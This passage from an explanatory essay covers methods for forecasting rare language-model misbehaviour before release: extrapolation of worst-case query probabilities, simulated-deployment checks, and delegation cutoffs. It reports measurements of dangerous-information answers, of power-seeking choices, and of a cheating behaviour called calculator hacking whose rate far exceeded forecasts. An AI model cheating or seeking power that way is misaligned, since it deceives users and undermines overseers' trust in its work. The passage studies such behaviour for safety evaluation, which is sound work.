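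A single p also hides differences between queries. Most may be harmless, while a few are worded in a way that often produces the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimated a separate probability for each test query and tried to predict the highest one in a much larger set. They converted each probability into −log(−log p), the Gumbel scale again, and used the ten highest values to make the forecast. On that scale, the highest value tends to rise by a constant amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so they could extend a straight line to the larger set.

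The team tested this on requests for dangerous information and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When it extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, its forecasts of the worst query's probability came within a factor of ten in 86% of the misuse cases. It also forecast the share of queries that would exceed a cutoff no test query had reached, and was typically off by a factor of six or seven. A normal curve fitted to all the queries on the same scale was off by a factor of thousands, so it is a bad guide to the far tail, where rare behaviours lie.

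These forecasts require the queries after release to resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues studied larger numbers of queries but not different kinds, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt. They also generated their queries with a language model, and in most of the misuse experiments they measured the probability of one particular output rather than the probability of any harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but it used a random split of 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each. If versions of one request landed on both sides of the split, the test was easier than forecasting for new requests.

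### Checking forecasts against real use

OpenAI has compared such predictions with what happened after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one. The rate of misbehaviour in these new replies was the forecast. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

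That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. But it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

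Its worst miss was on a kind of cheating called calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in the software tools available to the model, more than to changes in what users ask.

### Cutoffs outside the benchmark

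For practical purposes, the threshold that matters may not be on any test. Snell and colleagues note that in many practical and policy settings the quantity of interest may be fundamentally discontinuous. Delegating software work is a simple case. Suppose a programmer needs two hours to write a piece of code and half an hour to check an AI system's version, and writes it herself if the system has failed. If the system succeeds with probability p, delegating takes her on average

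30 + (1 − p) · 120 minutes.

At a success rate of 20%, delegating takes 126 minutes on average, so she is better off doing the work herself. At 30% it takes 114 minutes, so she should delegate every such task. The cutoff is 25%, which is the checking time divided by the writing time. Replacing exact match with partial credit would make the system's progress look smoother, but it wouldn't change the success rate at which she starts delegating.

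How abruptly an industry changes depends on how much these cutoffs vary. If they average 25% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the share of tasks worth delegating rises from 16% to 84% when the success rate improves from 20% to 30%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the share rises from 31% to 69%. Habit, price and distrust would make the change more gradual, as noise does in Falconer's model.

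A forecaster who predicted the success rate perfectly would still need to know the cutoffs, which can change independently of it. If automated tests reduced the programmer's checking time from 30 minutes to 12, delegation would become worthwhile at a success rate of 10%. Her use of AI could then jump even if the model stayed the same.
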